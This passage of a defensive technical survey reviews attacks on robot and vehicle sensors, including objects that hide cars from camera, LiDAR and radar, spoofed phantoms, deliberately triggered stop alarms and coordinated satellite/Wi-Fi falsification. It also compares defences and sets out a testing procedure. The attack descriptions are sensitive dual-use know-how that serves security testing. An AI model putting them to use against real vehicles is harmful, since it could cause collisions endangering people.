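A third system, *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025), needs no alarm. One neural network learned in a simulator to describe the drone's state, using information about which sensor was under attack and how strongly. A second network learned to produce the same description from the last 200 sensor readings alone, and the drone's controller uses that description.

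| System and test | Sensors attacked at once | Missions completed | Extra mission time | Extra processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLorean, three real drones and a ground robot | 1 to 5 | 92.5% | 2 to 13% (in simulation) | 5.5 to 9.2% |
| SpecGuard, real drone, 20 missions | 1 | 90% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| SpecGuard, real ground robot, 20 missions | 1 | 100% | 5.9% | 13.7% |
| ARMOR, simulated drone | 1 | 83 to 94%, depending on the sensor | Not given | Not given |

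None of the real vehicles crashed in these tests. But the researchers added false values to the sensor data in software, so the results are better evidence of how well the vehicles recover from bad data than of how well they handle physical attacks. SpecGuard's threat model also excludes LiDAR spoofing and projected images. DeLorean's recovery used 14 to 22% more battery during attacks.

Success rates also depend heavily on the test. DeLorean completed every mission in its own tests when only one sensor was under attack. In SpecGuard's tests, it recovered in only about 46% of missions, against SpecGuard's 92%, and most of its failures ended in collisions. DeLorean's tests assumed no obstacles and accepted a final position within 10 metres of the destination, whereas SpecGuard's included obstacles and allowed only 5 metres. A buyer should therefore ask what counted as a safe completion.

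ARMOR did much worse on attacks that were missing from its training. After training only on false satellite positions, it completed 60% of missions when the gyroscope was under attack. When the accelerometer was attacked as well, it completed 50% and crashed in 10%. Because ARMOR does not depend on an alarm, a missed detection cannot disable it, but operators would still need a detector to know when an attack was taking place.

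A drone in a swarm can use other drones as a reference. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), drones with an independent position reference helped correct the positions of the rest. During a simulated attack that grew by 1 centimetre per second for 400 seconds, the position error reached 3.6 metres without this correction and stayed near 0.5 metres with it.

### When stopping is dangerous

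*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out a sequence of responses for a robot with no safe action left: stop, back up to the last safe state, search for a new plan, and finally call a person. The first step depends on engineers having verified in advance that braking is safe wherever the robot operates. Braking may be safe throughout a fenced warehouse, but a stationary car on a motorway may cause a crash, and a car that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving.

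A drone cannot simply stop either. Hovering drains its battery and requires reliable motion data, and landing may put it in water, among people or in the attacker's hands. Landing may also be the attacker's goal. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes a drone overestimate its altitude, so that it descends until it lands.

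They also point out that a landing zone chosen before the flight may be unsafe when the drone needs it. They propose having an AI model examine the camera image and choose, for example, an empty roof rather than a crowded one. A separate program would check that the drone could reach the roof and land safely. They had not yet evaluated this design, and it would need protection against an attack on the same camera.

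Fallbacks often share sensors with the system they are meant to protect. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that one sensing or timing failure can undermine both the decision to act and the plan for recovery. For instance, a robot arm carrying a full mug can put it down safely only if it can still locate a suitable surface. Designers should test each fallback with the suspect sensor disconnected.

### Alarms triggered on purpose

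In one known attack, the attacker makes a self-driving car brake by faking a vehicle ahead of it. If the car also brakes whenever a check raises an alarm, the attack becomes easier, because the fake vehicle no longer has to be convincing and a crude burst of laser light might be enough to trigger the alarm.

If a 0.3-second laser burst makes a robot stop for 30 seconds, an attacker can keep it stationary with the laser on only 1% of the time. Stopping whenever any single check raises an alarm makes this attack easier, because the attacker can target the check that is easiest to trigger.

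Ignoring a sensor after an alarm gives attackers a different opportunity. An attacker could flood a car's LiDAR so that the car relies on its camera, then use a printed patch that the LiDAR would have exposed. The car should therefore drive more cautiously after it loses a sensor, even if the remaining sensors agree.

Designers can reduce what an attacker gains from a false alarm by making the first response mild and easy to reverse. They can also require several seconds of steady agreement before the robot relies on a sensor again, so that an attacker cannot switch the response on and off many times a second. In simulation, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman activated SpecGuard when there was no attack, and it broke no mission limits in 500 missions. The test is useful, but a real attacker would choose the worst moment, such as just before landing.

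### What a published test should report

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that overcautious monitors can cause frequent false stops. It recommends reporting normal task success, delay, number of interventions and recovery rate alongside the improvement in safety. The list below adds what else is needed to judge a defence against perception attacks.

| Item | What the authors should state |
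|---|---|
| Attack set | The sensors attacked, the strength and duration of the attacks, and whether they used physical signals or altered data |
| False alarms | The number per hour under the complete alarm rule, and the hours of normal operation tested |
| Delay | The average and longest time from the start of the attack to the robot's response, with the distance travelled at a stated speed |
| Weather | Separate results for rain, fog, wind and darkness, and how often the check was unavailable |
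| Hardware | The sensor models, the processor, and the delay while the robot's other software is running |
| Adaptive tests | Attacks by someone who knows the checks and thresholds, including attempts to trigger alarms on purpose |
| Outcome | Collisions, completed tasks and the number of stops or handovers, with and without an attack |

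## Testing the defences against attacks on several sensors at once

Most of the tests described so far attack only one sensor. Khan and colleagues surveyed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars and found that most dealt with a single sensor and only a few with sensor fusion. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explicitly excludes simultaneous attacks on both sensors. A coordinated attack is the hardest case for a cross-sensor check because it removes the disagreement that triggers the alarm.

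### What a cross-sensor check assumes

A cross-sensor check assumes that at least one relevant sensor still provides correct information during the attack. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that engineers also treat sensor fusion as a defence because, if one source escapes the attack, some fusion method could use it to correct the result.

The number of correct sensors a robot needs depends on how it handles disagreement between them. One is enough if the robot raises an alarm at any disagreement, but a majority vote among three sensors requires two. If the LiDAR and the camera both report a false car and only the radar reports an empty road, the robot accepts the car as real. The correct sensors must also be able to measure the property being checked. A radar, for example, cannot confirm the colour of a traffic light.

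The assumption also has to cover the detection models, because an adversarial object can mislead a model even when the sensor measures it correctly.

### How evasion rates combine

Suppose a robot responds when any of three checks raises an alarm, and an attacker evades each check in 20% of attempts. If the checks fail independently, the attacker evades all three in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of attempts. If they always fail together from a shared cause, the attacker evades all three in 20% of attempts.

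The failures of real checks are usually only partly independent. Suppose each of three checks fails in 20% of attempts, including 5% in which a shared cause defeats all three, and their other failures are independent. An attacker then evades all three in 5.4% of attempts. Adding a fourth check with the same weakness lowers this only to 5.1%. If all failures were independent, a fourth check would lower the evasion rate from 0.8% to 0.16%. Removing the shared cause would therefore help much more than adding another check.

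Fog, a common clock or a common power supply can affect several sensors at once. Electrical interference can also reach every sensor through shared wiring. As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues describe a dummy circuit that picks up the same interference as the real sensor but doesn't respond to what that sensor measures. A signal in the dummy circuit is evidence of interference.

### One object that a camera and a LiDAR both miss

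An object's shape affects both its camera image and its LiDAR points, so one object can mislead both detection models. Cao and colleagues used this in an attack called MSF-ADV (MSF stands for multi-sensor fusion). The attack takes a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moves points on its surface by up to 2 centimetres in each dimension until neither detection model finds the object. The attacker has full knowledge of both detection models.

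The team tested a cone, a bench and a child's toy car in 100 KITTI scenes each, using detection models from Apollo and Autoware. An attack succeeded only if both models missed the object, so no rule for combining their detections could have recovered it. Attacks succeeded in every scene with the cone and the bench, and in 91 to 97% of scenes with the toy car. Random changes of a similar size made the cone disappear in only 8% of scenes, so ordinary wear would rarely have the same effect.

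Those results come from objects inserted digitally into recorded data. The table compares them with the team's other tests.

| Test | Sensors | Failures with normal object | Failures with altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone inserted into recorded scenes | Camera and LiDAR | 0 of 100 scenes | 100 of 100 scenes |
| Full-size printed cube on a road | LiDAR only | 15 of 99 frames | 107 of 108 frames |
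| Miniature printed cone indoors | Camera and LiDAR | 1 of 20 positions | 18 of 20 positions |
| Simulated drives at 30 km/h | Camera and LiDAR | 0 of 100 drives | 100 of 100 drives |

A failure is a missed detection in the first three rows and a collision in the last. The team had lost access to its test car, so it never tested a full-size object against both sensors on a road. The evidence that one printed object fools both sensors therefore comes only from the miniature test.

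The defences that Cao and colleagues tried were only partly effective. The best filter, which smooths out isolated values in the sensor data, cut the cone attack's success rate from 100% to 66% without harming normal detection. Retraining the camera model on attacked images cut the bench attack's success rate to 69%. They did not test the filter against an attacker who had adapted to it, and earlier researchers had bypassed such filters.

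### Hiding a car from three sensors

Cao and colleagues suggested adding a radar but did not test one. Three years later, Zhu, Miao and colleagues hid a car from a camera, a LiDAR and a radar at the same time (*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, 2024).

The first test used an older attack, which places a printed object on a car's roof to hide the car from a camera and a LiDAR. In simulation, the camera almost never detected the car and the LiDAR detected it about half the time, but the radar detected it every time. Adding a radar therefore defeated this attack, which was not designed to fool radar.

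The new attack uses small boards with a printed pattern and metal foil. The pattern misleads the camera model, while the boards' LiDAR points mislead the LiDAR model. The foil reflects some of the radar signal away from the receiver, which makes the car's echo too weak to pass the detection threshold. A lower threshold might let the radar detect the car, but would also cause more false detections from trees and lamp posts.

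In the road test, two drones held two boards near a black saloon car while a test vehicle approached it from 30 metres away to 5 metres away. The boards had a total area of about 0.25 square metres. The table shows how often each sensor detected the saloon in 343 frames without the attack and 351 frames with it.

| Sensor | Detected without attack | Detected under attack |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 97% | 4% |
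| Camera | 99% | 7% |
| Radar | 100% | 0% |
| At least one of the three | 100% | 10% |

A designer could not predict this result from normal error rates. Without an attack, the LiDAR missed the car in 3% of frames and the camera in 1%. If those errors were independent, both would miss it in only 3 frames out of 10,000, and the radar would still detect it. The boards made all three sensors miss it in 90% of frames.

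Beyond 15 metres, no sensor detected the car in any frame. Between 5 and 10 metres, at least one sensor detected it in 24% of frames, but a tracker may discard such occasional detections as errors. When the team fed the results into Apollo's planning software, the simulated vehicle stopped 8 metres short of the car without the attack but collided with it under attack.

The attack worked about equally well at speeds from 8 to 32 km/h and when the team mounted the boards on the car as an advertisement and a roof sign. However, the attacker had full knowledge of the victim's detection system and had prepared the boards for a chosen road. The drone tests covered only two scenes. The camera model, YOLO v3, dates from 2018, and the LiDAR model, PointPillars, from 2019. In simulated tests on six other fusion systems, the attack reduced detection from 100% to between 0 and 10%.

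Zhu and colleagues tested one defence, which retrains the system to rely less on the places where boards do the most damage. On KITTI data, it reduced the attack's success rate from 94% to 50%, but a car that misses an obstacle in half of all frames is still unsafe.

### Why codes accept these objects

Neither the altered cone nor the boards send a false signal, so defences that use coded LiDAR pulses or coded lamps would not flag them, just as they don't flag other adversarial objects. A radar with random chirps would miss the saloon, as an ordinary radar would, because the saloon's genuine echo is too weak to detect.

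But the obstacles are still physically there, so a defender can still measure them. The rear of a car has an area of about 2.5 square metres, so boards of 0.25 square metres hide only about a tenth of it if they are close to the car. The LiDAR still receives points from the rest, even though the detection model no longer recognises them as a car.

A simpler check could ignore object types and test whether enough LiDAR points lie above the road in the robot's path. It would probably detect both the saloon and the altered cone, because it would not use the model that the attacker fooled. Neither team tested such a check. It would also react to exhaust fumes, spray and blowing leaves, so its alarms would justify slowing down more than braking hard.

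A temporal consistency check could help if the robot tracked the car before the boards arrived, but it would help less against an object that the detectors have missed from the start. *AdvMTO* (2026) describes such an attack, which hides an object from detectors that use a camera, a LiDAR and past frames. The attack's design process generates the data for both sensors from the same object and includes the earlier frames the detectors use.

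### Inventing an object for two sensors

An attacker usually needs false signals to make a robot detect an object that isn't there. In April 2026, Khan's *Cross-Modal Phantom* proposed combining an infrared projector, which would create a false object in the camera image, with a LiDAR spoofer, which would create matching points.

The researchers built no attack hardware and tested only the data that such an attack might produce. They took cars and pedestrians from recorded KITTI scenes, pasted them into other camera images and added matching LiDAR points 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detector reported 342 of the 400 phantom objects as real (176 of 200 cars and 166 of 200 pedestrians). A phantom counted as detected if the detector gave it the right label, roughly the right position and a confidence score above 0.5.

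It is unclear whether the camera contributed to these detections. The paper describes an early-fusion system that attaches image features to LiDAR points, but it does not name the network that supplied those features, and the only detector it names, PointPillars, uses only LiDAR in its standard form. The paper also reports no control test that combined the false points with an unaltered image, so the points alone might have produced all 342 detections.

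The experiment therefore shows that the detector accepts LiDAR points copied from real objects, but not that a matching camera image makes a phantom more convincing. The test did not include a separate cross-sensor check, so it also does not show that the attack can defeat one.

Three controls on the same 400 scenes would give a clearer answer: false points alone, a false image alone, and both together but in different places. If the system uses the camera, false points and a false image in the same place should succeed more often than false points alone.

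### What two spoofers have to match

An attacker carrying this out physically would have to make the false readings match in place and time, and keep them matched as the victim moves. Lining up the false LiDAR points with the false object in the image requires an estimate of how the victim's camera and LiDAR are mounted. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 30 metres away appears about 17 pixels wide. False LiDAR points half a metre too far to one side would miss the pedestrian's image completely.

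The attacker also needs a suitable surface for the projection. A flat road is poorly suited to a realistic upright figure. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the ground, its line of sight through a point 1.2 metres up on a pedestrian 30 metres away meets the road 150 metres ahead. The projected figure would have to stretch across 120 metres of road to look right. A wall would work better, but it also returns genuine LiDAR points, which the false ones would have to replace. An abstract pattern might need less space if it fooled the camera model without looking like a person.

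Both false readings must arrive close enough in time for the victim's software to combine them. According to Khan, cars typically align camera frames and LiDAR scans to within tens of milliseconds. If a car is driving straight at 60 km/h, a 100-millisecond mismatch changes the apparent height of the pedestrian 30 metres away by only about 6%. But if the car is turning at 10 degrees per second, the same mismatch moves the pedestrian 17 pixels sideways, a full body width. A cross-sensor check would therefore be more likely to expose a badly timed attack when the car is turning.

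Two spoofers must also succeed at the same time. If each works in 90% of frames and their failures are independent, both work in 81% of frames, but the chance that both work for ten frames in a row is only 12%. An attack that uses a single object to mislead every sensor does not have this weakness.

Sensor codes would make the two-spoofer attack even harder. The attacker would have to get the false LiDAR points past pulse fingerprinting, and a coded lamp can expose a projection that does not change with the lamp's light. Random firing times alone help less, because they change the distance of the false points but not their direction. This distorts the object's 3D shape, but the points still line up with the false image. As with the frustum attack, a check that compares only image positions would miss the distortion.

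### False positions from satellites and Wi-Fi

Coordinated attacks can also falsify a device's position. In *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) attacked smartphones, which combine satellite signals with the known locations of nearby Wi-Fi access points to estimate their position. In their coordinated attack, the false satellite and Wi-Fi signals pointed to the same wrong place.

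This attack defeats a check that relies on Wi-Fi to verify the satellite signals. Liu and Papadimitratos instead calculate positions from many different groups of signals, such as those from four satellites or three access points. Groups of genuine signals give similar positions, so the software can raise an alarm if the phone's reported position doesn't match them. It can then discard the outlying groups and estimate the true position from the rest.

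The method still needs enough genuine signals. Suppose a phone receives signals from 8 genuine access points and needs at least 3 to calculate a position. These access points form 219 groups of 3 or more. By the paper's counting rule, two coordinated false access points create 92 groups that could support a wrong position, so the method can recover the true one if measurement errors are negligible. Three create about 228, which is more than the genuine total, so recovery is no longer guaranteed. Signals from satellites and phone masts can help by adding genuine groups.

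The 2024 field data cover only satellite spoofing. They come from Jammertest, an event in Norway with live jamming and spoofing. In 68 drives, the method detected about 80% of the attacked intervals at a 5% false alarm rate and 90% at a 10% rate. A robot that checked its position once a second at the 5% setting would have a false alarm about every 20 seconds.

Liu and Papadimitratos tested the coordinated attack separately, on five walking routes in Kista, Sweden. They fed the false satellite signals into the phone by cable and broadcast the false Wi-Fi signals over the air. The method detected slightly fewer attacks than in the Jammertest data, but improved detection by 41 to 48% over an earlier method that trusted Wi-Fi and phone networks. A Kalman filter that used the phone's motion sensors detected hardly any of these attacks because the false position drifted slowly.

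The recovered positions were much less accurate than a robot needs for steering. In the coordinated test, the median error was 33 metres, compared with 96 metres for Google's location service. In the Jammertest data, it was 75 metres, compared with Google's 34. The method would be more useful for warning a robot to slow down or switch to another source of position data.

### Which defences have been tested

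The table separates test results from inferences based on how each attack works. It omits the arm check that compares a camera with joint sensors, because none of these attacks targets a robot arm.

| Defence | Altered object against camera and LiDAR | Boards against camera, LiDAR and radar | Phantom from two spoofers | False satellite and Wi-Fi signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded LiDAR pulses | Inferred: no help, the echoes are genuine | Inferred: no help, the echoes are genuine | Inferred: helps unless the attacker gets past the code | Not applicable |
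| Coded lamp | Inferred: no help, the object reflects the code | Inferred: no help, the boards reflect the code | Inferred: helps if the projection does not copy the code | Not applicable |
| Comparing detections from different sensors | Tested: fails when both models miss the object | Tested: fails in 90% of frames | Inferred: fails if the two forgeries match | Tested: weak if the check trusts Wi-Fi |
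| Adding a radar | Inferred: helps if the radar detects the object | Tested: no help, the radar detected nothing | Inferred: helps unless the attacker also spoofs the radar | Not applicable |
| Comparing with earlier readings | Inferred: little help if the robot never detected the object | Inferred: helps if the robot tracked the car earlier | Inferred: helps if the phantom appears or moves implausibly | Tested: a Kalman filter detects hardly any slow drift |
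| Retraining the detection models | Tested: 69% of attacks still succeed | Tested in simulation: 50% still succeed | Not tested | Not applicable |
| Comparing many groups of position signals | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Tested: better than the older methods, but needs enough genuine signals |

### A procedure for testing several sensors

A robot with three sensors has seven possible sets of attacked sensors: three single sensors, three pairs and all three together. With five sensors, there are 31 sets. If engineers don't have time to test every set equally, they can begin with the sensors that most influence the result. Zhu and colleagues estimated each sensor's influence by changing one part of their attack at a time. LiDAR accounted for 81% of the influence in one fusion network and radar for 99% in another, while the sensors had almost equal influence in a system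 that fused finished detections.

At every stage, the attacker should know the checks and their thresholds. FlyTrap showed why this matters, because it usually triggered PercepGuard's alarm until its designers adapted it to that check. The following procedure applies the same principle to several sensors:

1. List everything that the sensors and checks share, including power, wiring, clocks, software and training data.
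2. Run the robot without an attack, then with harmless versions of the attack objects, such as an ordinary cone or plain boards. This measures false alarms and normal missed detections.
3. Attack each sensor alone. Design the attack to cause the most harm without an alarm, and include slow attacks that stay just below the thresholds.
4. Attack each pair of sensors with matching false readings. Repeat the test with each half of the attack alone and with deliberate mismatches in place and time, to find out whether the system really compares the sensors.
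5. Attack all the sensors together, first with one object or shared cause and then with separate devices.
6. Repeat the most successful attacks with physical objects or signals while the robot is moving. Record whether it responded early enough to avoid harm, as well as whether an alarm went off.

For a robot arm, the pair test could combine an adversarial patch with altered joint readings that place the arm where the patch is. This would test the main assumption behind the camera-joint check.

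Engineers should record the result of every check in every run, so that they can compare the joint evasion rate with the rate expected from independent checks. Suppose an attacker evades each of three checks in 60 of 300 runs. If the checks failed independently, the attacker would evade all three in about 2 runs. If the attacker evades all three in 45 runs, the checks almost certainly share a weakness. If no attempt evades all three in 300 independent runs, the true joint evasion rate is probably below 1% for that attack under those conditions. Successive frames from one drive are not independent, so they do not count as separate runs.
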